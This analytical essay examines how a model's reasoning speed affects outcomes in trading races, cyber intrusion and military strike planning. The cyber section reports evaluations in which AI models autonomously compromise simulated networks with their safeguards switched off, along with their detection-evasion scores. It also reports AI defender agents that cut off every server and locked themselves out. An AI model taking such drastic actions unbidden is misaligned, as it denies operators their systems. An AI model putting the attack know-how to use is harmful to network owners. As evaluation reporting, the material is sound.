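A slow trader can lose money without trying to race. Firms outside the top six had posted 58 per cent of the offers, by value, that other traders took in races. If a trading agent posts an offer on a FTSE 100 share and then thinks about its next move for 19 minutes, about 20 races will take place in that share in the meantime. Any of them could leave the agent with a bad trade if its offer is stale.

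### Faster than a single token

The fastest trading uses no language model. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes how firms put their servers in the exchange's own data centre and build their trading rules into field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. The fastest circuit on record starts to send its order within 13.9 nanoseconds of receiving all the market data it needs, about the time light takes to travel four metres.

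The table compares trading times with those of language models. The last column divides each time by 10 microseconds, the upper end of the most common range of winning leads in London.

| Event | Time | Multiple of a 10-microsecond lead |
|---|---|---|
| Record for a trading circuit | 13.9 nanoseconds | 0.001 |
| Fastest reaction to an exchange message, London 2015 | 29 microseconds | 3 |
| One token at 750 tokens per second | 1.3 milliseconds | 133 |
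| One decision by the best model in HFTBench | 0.71 seconds | 71,000 |
| Stronger model in the worked example | 80 seconds | 8 million |
| Weaker model in the worked example | 1,120 seconds | 112 million |

The lead that usually decides a race is less than a hundredth of the time even OpenAI's Ultrafast service takes to produce one token. The stronger model has no advantage over the weaker one, because the race is over before either can answer. HFTBench, the simulated market in which a model that took 0.71 seconds earned the most, represents a much slower kind of trading.

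A firm can still use large models beforehand to help find the rules that its circuits apply. It may have weeks for this, so a model that needs 14 times as many tokens can be just as useful. However, a rival that finds the same rule a month earlier can profit from it for that month. *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* (McMurray) describes how trading firms train their own language models on clusters of graphics chips to help find useful signals in messy data such as satellite images. *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* (Mannix, 2026) attributes the models' usefulness in research to their progress in mathematics. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) describes uses further removed from trading, with Citadel Securities using AI to flag internal projects that may run into trouble and Bridgewater using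 it to suggest research questions.

Preparation can work well when the form of the news is predictable, as it is with government economic statistics. Traders know the release time in advance, the figures arrive in machine-readable form, and a program can compare them with the consensus forecast, as *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) explains. The program can therefore follow a rule that its designers chose long before. *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2016) found that the prices of the S&P 500 fund and futures responded to surprises within five milliseconds. Profits from fast trading were roughly $19,000 per release in the fund and $50,000 in the futures, and had not grown as prices reacted faster.

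### Trading on the news

A news story or company filing usually requires more interpretation than a single statistic, so a better model or a longer chain of reasoning might find something a fixed rule would miss. Some investors already use language models for this. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao in which trading volume fell markedly during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with recent news.

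Reports of profitable trading agents need careful reading. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies, including 80 that tested a system's trading decisions in a simulated or real market. Only 47 of the 80 included explicit trading costs, and only 50 split their data chronologically. The survey also lists latency among the main obstacles for such agents.

Language models are good at predicting how a share will react to a headline. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested GPT-4 on headlines published after its training data ended. Portfolios based on its scores were right about the initial reaction on about 90 per cent of days, but that reaction came too early for an ordinary trader to exploit. The scores also predicted some of the later movement, especially in small companies and after bad news. *Exstill* also cites a finding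 from the same research that the profits shrink as more traders use such models.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) examined whether overnight news still predicts price moves after the market opens. Models read news about S&P 500 companies published between the previous close and 9.15 a.m., 15 minutes before trading began. The test covered 13,748 cases from January to July 2026, and the researchers fixed their analysis plan before seeing the results. For three commercial models, the correlation between their readings of the news and the overnight price move was 0.074 to 0.077. The correlation with the move after the opening was about zero, so the opening price already reflected the news.

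A model that Dehkordi and colleagues trained specifically for the task looked more promising at first. Its readings had a correlation of 0.065 with the whole day's move in the last trial period, but only 0.020 in the final test. None of the planned strategies held up once the researchers accounted for trading costs and the number of variants they had tried.

All these models choose among set answers without writing out any reasoning, so a slower model might have found something they missed. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) tested agents that reason in several stages. Five models from four companies made decisions about 56 large American companies before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 days on which bad news had accompanied a share price fall of at least 3 per cent. The agents used information available at the close of trading and bought or sold at the next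 opening, so they had the whole night to reason.

No agent did better than simple strategies such as buying before every announcement, and dividing the decision into stages changed little. One agent bought after 96 per cent of the falls, so it was hardly selective. The only gains came from past events memorised in training. Given only a company's stock-market symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted the direction of the price move for 59.2 per cent of announcements made before its training data ended and 53.3 per cent of later ones. The weaker model in the worked example could have finished its 19 minutes of reasoning with hours to spare, but these results give little reason to expect that reasoning to be profitable.

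Some news takes weeks to affect prices fully. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 American shares. From five trading days before publication to the close of publication day, prices moved 0.58 per cent in the direction of the news, but most of that move reversed over the next 20 trading days. The paper then compared these shares with others that had received neutral coverage, to separate the effect of the news from a general drift in prices. After this correction, prices kept moving in the direction of the news for weeks after earnings reports and other news with definite numbers, but reversed after softer stories such as changes of leadership.

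A delay of minutes hardly matters when prices drift for weeks. If such a drift is spread evenly over five trading days, the 17-minute gap between the stronger and the weaker model amounts to missing less than 1 per cent of it. Even a quick answer can come too late if a rumour has already moved the price. Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that prices moved 0.36 per cent in the direction of a rumour on the day it appeared, and only 0.01 per cent on the day of the next ordinary report on the same subject.

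The same study shows how a trading firm could use a fast classifier to pick out the few news stories worth analysing with a slower model. The researchers used a small GPT model to label about 129,000 articles by subject, then trained a much smaller classifier, with 82 million parameters, on those labels. The classifier sorts 125 to 160 articles per second on a laptop and agreed with the GPT model on the main subject 87.5 per cent of the time.

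Reasoning time could decide the outcome of a trade in the first minutes after an unexpected story. Wang notes that prices reflect news within minutes, so an answer after 80 seconds might catch part of the price move and one after 19 minutes would probably catch none. Neither Wang nor Dehkordi and colleagues measured this interval, because their simulated trades took place at the opening or at other fixed times.

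### Auctions and speed bumps

Budish, Cramton and Shim blame the arms race on the rule that exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then matches them together. Orders in the same batch compete on price rather than arrival time. In the earlier example, firms that wanted the share at £10.00 would have to outbid one another until the price was close to £10.02, leaving little profit for the winner. The owner of the stale quote could also cancel it before the batch closed.

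Batch auctions turn the race into a deadline contest for everyone who can respond within the interval. A firm with a lead of 10 microseconds benefits only if the batch closes during those 10 microseconds. With a 100-millisecond interval, the chance of that is one in 10,000. The table gives the chance that the faster side gets into an earlier auction than its rival if the news arrives at a random moment. The leads of 69 and 1,040 seconds come from the worked example, where the stronger model leads by 69 seconds if both sides generate 750 tokens per second and by 1,040 seconds if both generate 50.

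| Time between auctions | Lead of 10 microseconds | Lead of 69 seconds | Lead of 1,040 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 minute | Almost 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | Almost 0 | 1.9% | 29% |
| 1 day | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Auctions every 100 milliseconds would remove most of the advantage of a faster cable but would not help the weaker language model. Running at standard speed, the model would need auctions hours apart to compete on nearly equal terms, and investors would have to wait that long to trade.

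American exchanges already hold an auction each morning to set the opening price. When news comes out the evening before, the weaker model has plenty of time to prepare, but so does everyone else. Much of the price change also happens in trading before the opening. The results of Dehkordi and colleagues suggest that trading in this auction on equal terms brings no profit, because the opening price already reflects the news.

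A speed bump is a deliberate delay that an exchange applies to incoming messages. If the delay is the same for everyone, the first message to arrive is still the first to take effect. An exchange can protect the owners of stale quotes by delaying only the orders that accept an offer, while letting cancellations through at once. The owner then has until the delay ends to withdraw the offer and no longer has to be the fastest. The American exchange IEX instead delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, but updates the prices of certain orders itself without the delay.

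Cboe EDGA, the Chicago Stock Exchange, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange also proposed speed bumps between 2016 and 2019. Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus among regulators on whether to intervene. When an exchange delays only some orders, investors may try to accept an offer and find that its owner has withdrawn it during the delay.

Some traders deny that there is a problem. Bill Harts, head of a lobby group for high-frequency traders, called widespread latency arbitrage a "myth", and Bartlett and McCrary found little evidence that fast traders pick off stale quotes around American trades priced on the slower public data feed. The London data are more direct evidence because they include failed attempts, and they show that such races are common there. But Aquilina and colleagues agree with the sceptics that the cost is too small for households saving for retirement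 to worry about.

Exchanges have a financial reason to keep the race for speed going. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that competition keeps trading fees low, but exchanges can still profit by selling speed, through fast data feeds and space for servers near their own. An exchange that made small differences in speed irrelevant would have less to sell. All 13 American stock exchanges used the continuous order book in 2020, according to that year's version of the paper.

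In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batch auctions would also make brief, sudden crashes less likely, because more offers would be available to absorb large orders. Both this effect and the 17 per cent saving are predictions. Aquilina and colleagues estimated the saving from a market with continuous trading. Taiwan's stock exchange used to match orders in batches every five seconds, but switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

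## Cyber intrusion and response

A break-in to a computer network can last minutes or months, so even a slow language model has time to take part in some stages of it, whereas a London trading race ends before a model can produce a single token. Three time constraints apply at different points in a break-in, and the benefit of speed differs for each. In the table, "patch" means a software update that repairs a flaw.

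| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | Kind of contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | An attacker starts looking for a way in | The attacker finds one, or the owner notices or closes the gap | Deadline contest with an unknown, often distant deadline |
| Patching | A flaw becomes public | The owner installs the patch, or an attacker uses the flaw | Race at each organisation |
| Breakout | An intruder controls a first machine | The intruder reaches other machines, or the defender cuts off the first | Race, then a changing situation |

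### Searching before anyone notices

An attacker looking for a weak point from outside can usually take their time. If the owner leaves a weak point open for a month, a stronger model that finds it in four hours gets in, and so does a weaker model that takes 14 times as long, or 56 hours. The two-day delay matters little to the attacker. If the owner finds and closes weak points within a day, only the stronger model succeeds.

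*More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how much larger token budgets help models with cyber tasks. It covers narrow tasks and a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. About 8 per cent of the narrow tasks were solved only when models could use 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. AISI estimates that the range, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

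Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. Token use rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. As a guide, AISI gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These round figures rise roughly a thousandfold from an hour to a 40-hour week, while the formula allows at most a 40-fold rise. Neither the formula nor the round figures are a safe basis for predicting how many tokens a long attack would need.

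Newer models gained more from a larger token budget. AISI rates each model by the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 for the current frontier models. The recent model could therefore handle longer tasks with the large budget than the frontier models could with the small one. If each doubling of its budget lengthened these tasks by the same proportion, it would reach two hours with about 16 million tokens, a token multiplier of about six. But when both sides had 50 million tokens, the gap between them was ten hours, up from 80 minutes when both had 2.5 million.

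*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's study, reports tests of five models on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Three were still improving at the limit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off, apparently because the task was beyond its ability. On the narrow tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

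The models had a perfect verifier in the tests, because the system notified them when they had completed a task. A real attacker often has something similar, since an attempted break-in either works or fails. AISI, like Ord, expects extra compute to help most in such cases.

Parallel attempts are less useful against a single target. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among several attempts helped least on tasks where the model's actions change a lasting environment. Their tests covered programming and mathematics, but an intruder's actions also change a lasting environment. An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can instead use extra instances to attack more companies. If the weaker model succeeds against one company in 200 and the stronger against one in 20, an attacker using the weaker model needs ten times as many targets for the same number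 of break-ins, but can attack them all at once.

### Published times for a whole attack

AISI's budgets count input tokens as well as the output and reasoning tokens that the model generates, so dividing them by output speed overstates how long the model runs. At 50 tokens per second, that calculation gives about a week for 30 million tokens. An agent may send its record of the work so far to the model at every step, so the same text can count many times, and the hardware processes input much faster than it generates output.

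McFadyen and colleagues report that on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, a time limit of 3.3 hours corresponds to about 7.3 million total tokens. At that rate, roughly 610 tokens per second, 30 million tokens would take just under 14 hours. The rate is 12 times faster than simple division suggests, but it is only a rough guide because it will differ for other models and tasks.

Measured times are available for Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in, and its security controls are stronger (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The times and costs in the table come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

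| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra took 2.8 times as long as its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to reach the same goal, at about the same cost per hour. If the owner noticed nothing for two days, the attacker's only penalty for the extra 27 hours would be $261. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

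GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret. AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Without a run under those conditions, it is unclear whether the model lacked the ability or just needed a larger budget.

The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than intended, as if they already had a foothold. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no team to watch for intruders and respond. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The test therefore shows how long a capable model needs when no one responds to the attack. In the next version, AISI plans to measure breaking in separately from moving around inside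 the network.

Attackers outside the laboratory already use cheap models in this way. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks that combine freely available hacking software with open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found these attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent than people working without such tools, and that they searched more thoroughly. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness. They can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, and a better model would help them little with targets like that.

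### After a flaw becomes public

A software maker that announces a flaw usually offers a patch with it. Attackers can read the announcement too, so each organisation using the software has to install the patch before an attacker exploits the flaw. The attacker has to work out how to use the flaw, which a model can speed up. The organisation may have to find every affected machine, test the patch and wait for a time when a restart will do little harm, and much of that delay doesn't depend on a model's speed.

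Suppose the stronger model needs one hour to prepare an attack and the weaker one needs 14 hours. An organisation that takes three days to install patches is vulnerable to both, while one that takes eight hours is vulnerable only to the stronger model. Quick patching therefore makes the difference between attackers' models matter more, because it stops the slower ones first. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours.

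An attacker who will accept any victim loses targets gradually as organisations install the patch, instead of winning or losing a single race. If half of the remaining unprotected organisations install it every ten days, 93 per cent of those unprotected at the start are still vulnerable after one day, and 38 per cent after two weeks. A delay of 13 hours would reduce the number of possible victims by less than 4 per cent.

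Security Today's *AI Arms Race Accelerates as Cyber Breakout Times Drop to Seconds* reports that attackers were already using 42 per cent of the vulnerabilities in one company's data before they became public. In those cases there was no race after disclosure, because the contest had taken place earlier, between attackers and software makers searching for the same flaw. Those searches can run for weeks, so a software maker with a mediocre model can compete if it has plenty of computing power.

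Software makers are now finding a great many flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that major companies fix hundreds in a single update and that Linux developers fixed more than a thousand in the operating system's core in one month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. However, each patch protects only the organisations that install it, and a longer list of patches can take every organisation longer to install. A system's owner may then gain more from a model that ranks patches by urgency than from one that finds more flaws.

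### From one machine to the rest of the network

The first machine an intruder breaks into, such as an employee's laptop, is often of little value in itself. The intruder then tries to reach other machines that hold more important data or control more of the network. Security companies call the time from first entry to this spread the breakout time. A defender who cuts off the first machine before the intruder reaches others has usually contained the damage.

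CrowdStrike, an American security company, put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. According to Security Today's summary of the company's 2026 figures, data theft in some cases began within four minutes of the first entry. A long-standing rule of thumb gives defenders one minute to detect an intruder, ten to investigate and 60 to repair the damage. A team that meets the first two targets finishes investigating after 11 minutes, 18 minutes before the average breakout. That leaves enough time to cut off the machine, but not to complete the full repair.

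Figures from a second company, Palo Alto Networks, suggest a similar pace. In a quarter of its cases, attackers went from first entry to confirmed data theft in 72 minutes, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How AI gives cybercriminals machine-speed attack capability*. Data theft comes later than breakout, and this figure describes the faster cases rather than the average, so it is compatible with the breakout figure but does not exactly confirm it. Both companies sell products for faster detection and response. They also see mainly their own customers' incidents, and their data omit undetected intrusions.

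A 27-second breakout probably relied more on a script prepared in advance than on a model reasoning during the attack. In that time, GPT-6 Astra could write about 1,300 tokens at standard speed, enough for a few simple decisions. A script needs no tokens, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may have nothing to work out. When an attack is scripted, the quality of the model matters only in preparing the script, as with trading circuits. The 29-minute average leaves much more time for reasoning, and even the weaker model in the worked example would finish with ten minutes to spare.

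Most human defenders are far slower than this. In *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), a survey by the vendor SimSpace, 41 per cent of organisations reported taking one to six hours to detect an intrusion, 24 per cent reported taking less than an hour, and about a fifth did not know. Response times were similar, with 42 per cent taking one to six hours and 26 per cent less than an hour.

A slow model is hardly a handicap for an attacker unless defenders respond quickly. Suppose an attacker with a stronger model spreads through a network in 5 minutes and one with a weaker model takes 70. A team that needs two hours to detect and respond loses to both, while a team that needs 20 minutes stops the weaker attacker but still loses to the stronger one.

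The stages after breakout have also become shorter. Criminals used to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. Taylor Reed of Palo Alto Networks says more of them now skip encryption, which takes time and is easy to notice, and go straight to stealing data. That removes a step during which a slow defender might have caught them.

### Isolating a machine before the facts are clear

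Cutting a machine off from the network takes very little reasoning. A fixed rule or a small classifier can do it within a second of an alarm, which is fast enough even for a 27-second breakout. It also gives a slow model time to think. However, most alarms are false, so isolating a machine after every alarm would usually be unnecessary.

Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and its detection program wrongly flags one in a thousand each day. It raises ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If there are two real intrusions a year and the program catches both, the chance that a flagged machine really has an intruder is about one in 1,800. Whether to isolate it at once depends on two costs. Immediate isolation pays if

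chance of an intruder > cost of the interruption ÷ (cost of the interruption + loss prevented)

For a laptop, the interruption might cost £200 and the loss prevented might be £1 million. The threshold is then one in 5,000, so the company should isolate every flagged laptop without further reasoning. For a server that runs a hospital's records, an interruption might cost £500,000. The threshold is then one in three, and the alarm alone falls far short of it. Further reasoning has to raise the estimate from one in 1,800 to one in three, and whether that takes 80 seconds or 19 minutes can affect how far the intruder gets.

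Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that this problem gives attackers an advantage in using AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his argument. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt usually has few consequences. A defender acts on systems that people are using, and often can't tell whether an action has worked. A patch that disables remote access, or a rule that blocks a business function, can cause the damage the defender wants to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. The NCSC advises organisations to judge an automatic action by its reach, impact, importance, predictability and reversibility.

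A person's approval can take longer than the model's thinking. The table adds this approval time to the times in the worked example, assuming that the defender notices the intruder immediately.

| Human approval | Defender with the stronger model | Defender with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 min 20 s | 18 min 40 s |
| 10 minutes | 11 min 20 s | 28 min 40 s |
| 60 minutes | 61 min 20 s | 78 min 40 s |

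When approval takes ten minutes, both defenders act before the average breakout at 29 minutes, but the one with the weaker model has only 20 seconds to spare. When approval takes an hour, both act too late, and the better model doesn't help contain the first machine. Faster output would help the defender with the weaker model, but not when approval takes an hour. In that case, shortening the approval would help both defenders.

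Chismon considers automatic defence too immature to rely on and recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports for human analysts. The rule for laptops is a different kind of automation because its actions are narrow, predictable and easy to undo. The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents are meant to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and essential services.

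### AI attackers against live AI defenders

Few tests include a defender that responds. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include one, because models may soon solve every range in which the targets stay passive. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware. Alias2-mini comes from Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work.

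In the first set of tests, each session lasted an hour and the attacker had to collect hidden pieces of text, called flags, from a simulated network.

| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent in control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

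The two defender models did equally well in almost every test. On the smaller network, alias2-mini finished securing the machines in 3 to 5 minutes and Opus in 4 to 15. Without a defender, the attacker needed 29 minutes to take its first flag there. Even the slowest defence was therefore ready in time, so the result does not show that the small model's speed was useful. Against a faster attacker, the two models' results might have differed.

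The scoring also made drastic action look better than it would in a real company, because it counted flags that the attacker failed to take and subtracted nothing for servers that staff could no longer use. On the larger network, the successful defenders made every server unreachable. One agent protecting a single machine locked itself out.

Harder tests, on ranges built for professional and military training, showed that a fast defender can still fail. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a description of the network and its administrators' passwords. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker captured all 16 machines when they were undefended and none when either model defended them, though security measures already in place helped alias2-mini. On a company network, the Opus defender cut the number of captured machines by 45 per cent and slowed the attacker by a factor of three.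 Alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times as fast as Opus and removed malicious software that Opus had left in place. But it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out again, and the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

Alias2-mini was much worse at attacking than Opus. It took no flags in eight one-hour scenarios, while Opus took 41 per cent. In a larger exercise with 27 flags, Alias2-mini took one in nearly eight hours, while Opus took 14 in about the same time. Several copies of Opus working in parallel also took 14. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not run Alias2-mini for longer than Opus, so it is unclear how much more time would have helped, but its score of zero after an hour suggests that time was not its only limitation.

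Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier contest in which AI agents attacked and defended simultaneously, with no statistically significant difference between the two roles. This is weak evidence that the roles are balanced, because a small contest can easily miss a moderate difference. The newer tests suggest that the outcome depends more on the defender's position. A defending agent that controlled every machine and had a few minutes to prepare beat an attacker, while an equally good agent on one machine could barely slow the same attacker down.

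### When an attacker can afford to wait

A weaker model with ample compute has good reason to attack patiently. It can do most of its thinking before it interacts with the target and prepare scripts for the steps it expects to take once inside. GPT-6 Astra's time on Zero Energy cost about $10 an hour, so even a search of several weeks costs less than many companies pay for a day of expert advice. RAND also observed one model saving time and money by building on a different model's progress from an earlier attack, so a weak attacker may not need to do all of the work itself.

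Patience helps attackers only if they stay unnoticed, and current models are not especially good at that. The NCSC found the attacks it had seen noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future tools might be quieter. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and using vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored only 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

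A weaker model may also be detected more often because it takes more steps. Suppose each action on the network has a 1 per cent chance of alerting the defender. A stronger model that needs 20 actions goes undetected 82 per cent of the time, while a weaker one that needs 14 times as many, or 280, does so only 6 per cent of the time. Waiting longer between actions or generating output faster would not change those odds. The weaker model avoids this problem only if it uses its extra tokens for thinking, which the defender cannot see, instead of for further attempts on the target.

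After an alert, the attacker has to act on a network that is changing. The defender may replace passwords, disconnect machines and close the route the attacker came in by, so a long plan can be out of date before it is finished, as in the experiments with running games. A quick response matters most at this stage, but it still has to be a good one, as alias2-mini's loss of 11 machines shows. Unlike the defender, the attacker can also withdraw and try another organisation, where the search clock starts again.

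Defenders can also have a slow model examine their own network for weeks, with better access than any outsider has, including full documentation and permission to look everywhere. Palo Alto Networks found that preventable gaps had enabled more than 90 per cent of the breaches it investigated, and the NCSC considers that established good practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. By closing those gaps early, defenders avoid many contests in which a quicker attacker would have the advantage.

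The organisation can also give much of the human approval in advance. An intruder can attack at three in the morning on a public holiday, when the person who has to approve a response is asleep. If managers have already decided which machines an automatic system may disconnect, and for how long, the system can respond to an alarm on one of them in about a second. For other machines, the response still has to wait for someone to approve it.

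## Battlefield decisions

Armed forces face the same choice between acting at once and checking first, and they were debating it long before they had AI. Much of that debate goes back to John Boyd, a fighter pilot and colonel in the US Air Force, who described combat as a cycle of four steps, often called the OODA loop after their initials. A pilot observes the other aircraft, orients (works out what is happening and what it means), decides on a manoeuvre and acts, then starts again.

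### Boyd's cycle and its critics

Boyd developed the idea partly from air combat in the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could outclimb the American F-86, but American pilots won most of the fights. Boyd pointed out that the F-86 had powered controls and a better view from the cockpit, which let its pilots switch between manoeuvres more quickly. This became the basis for the claim that the side with the quicker cycle wins. Each action by the quicker side changes the situation before the slower side has dealt with the last change, so the slower side keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. The planning agent that Wen and colleagues tested in Snake lost in the same way.

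American commanders still use this argument. Two weeks into the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, praised AI tools for helping leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer and scholar, argues in *Science, Strategy and War* (2007) that the popular version leaves out most of Boyd's theory. Boyd considered orientation the most important step, because people's experience and assumptions affect what they notice and which options occur to them. A commander who misreads the situation and speeds up the cycle will only make mistakes sooner. In Boyd's later diagrams, orientation can also lead straight to action, as when a unit follows a stored plan. Jim Storr, a former British Army officer, doubts that military units work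 in cycles, because they observe continuously, even while acting, and make major decisions only occasionally. Deciding faster therefore often gains them little.

A simple calculation shows how speed and judgement trade off. Suppose a good decision gains as much as a bad one loses, and a share p of decisions is good. Then

average gain per minute = (2p − 1) ÷ minutes per decision

Longer reasoning can be worth a slower decision cycle if it improves decisions enough. A side that is right 55 per cent of the time and decides every minute gains 0.1 units a minute, while a side that is right 80 per cent of the time and decides every three minutes gains 0.2 units a minute. If fewer than half of a side's decisions are good, deciding faster increases its losses, as it did for the small models that lost money in HFTBench.

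### How long a strike takes

A strike has five stages: sensing, analysis, approval, weapon flight and damage assessment. The Iran war and recent US Air Force tests provide times for several of these, though from different operations.

Information from a sensor may take a long time to reach the people who need it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that, according to the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. In the analysis stage, staff identify a target and plan how to attack it. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, cuts this work from hours or days to minutes. Cooper has said that AI cut some processes from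 hours or days to seconds.

Human reviewers normally recheck targets chosen in advance 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti. Urgent targets must be approved much faster. The weapon then has to reach the target. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 880 kilometres an hour, so it takes half an hour to cover 440 kilometres.

The table combines some of these times for an urgent strike at that distance. It assumes approval takes ten minutes. The 19 minutes for manual planning come from an Air Force experiment, and the two models are the ones from the worked example.

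| Stage | Without AI | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on the sighting | 25 min | 3 s | 3 s |
| Planning | 19 min | 1 min 20 s | 18 min 40 s |
| Approval | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Missile flight | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Total | 84 min | 41 min 23 s | 58 min 43 s |

Even instant planning would remove only 23 per cent of the 84 minutes. Passing on information faster saves more time, and that depends on communications and sorting as well as reasoning. The stronger model plans 14 times faster than the weaker one, but the whole strike is only 1.4 times faster. Firing the missile from half the distance would save 15 minutes, almost as much as switching from the weaker model to the stronger.

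Those minutes matter for mobile targets such as missile launchers, but not for fixed ones such as bridges. If half of all mobile launchers leave their position within an hour, a launcher will still be there 62 per cent of the time with the stronger model, 51 per cent with the weaker one and 38 per cent without AI.

Damage assessment starts after the weapon lands and can take far longer than all the earlier stages. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two of the three standard assessment stages took up to a week after one American strike in February. Planning in seconds helps little if the commander needs the assessment before choosing the next target.

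### Plans by the thousand

In 2025 the US Air Force compared people and machines at the planning stage in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the first experiment, held in April, companies and military programmers built prototype software to speed up decisions, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The next two measured how quickly machines could produce courses of action, which are detailed plans for attacking given targets with the available aircraft and weapons.

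| | People | Machines | Usable plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy similar for both, with one program at 70% |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Less than 1 minute | People 48%, best machines 97% |

Major General Robert Claude, the source of the times for DASH 2, told reporters that not all the machines' plans would have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). The official account in Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* is more enthusiastic. It puts the software's accuracy on a par with people's and reports that a single adjustment to one program would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted the contrast between the general's caution and the press release,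 but the two accounts are compatible because people's plans often don't work either.

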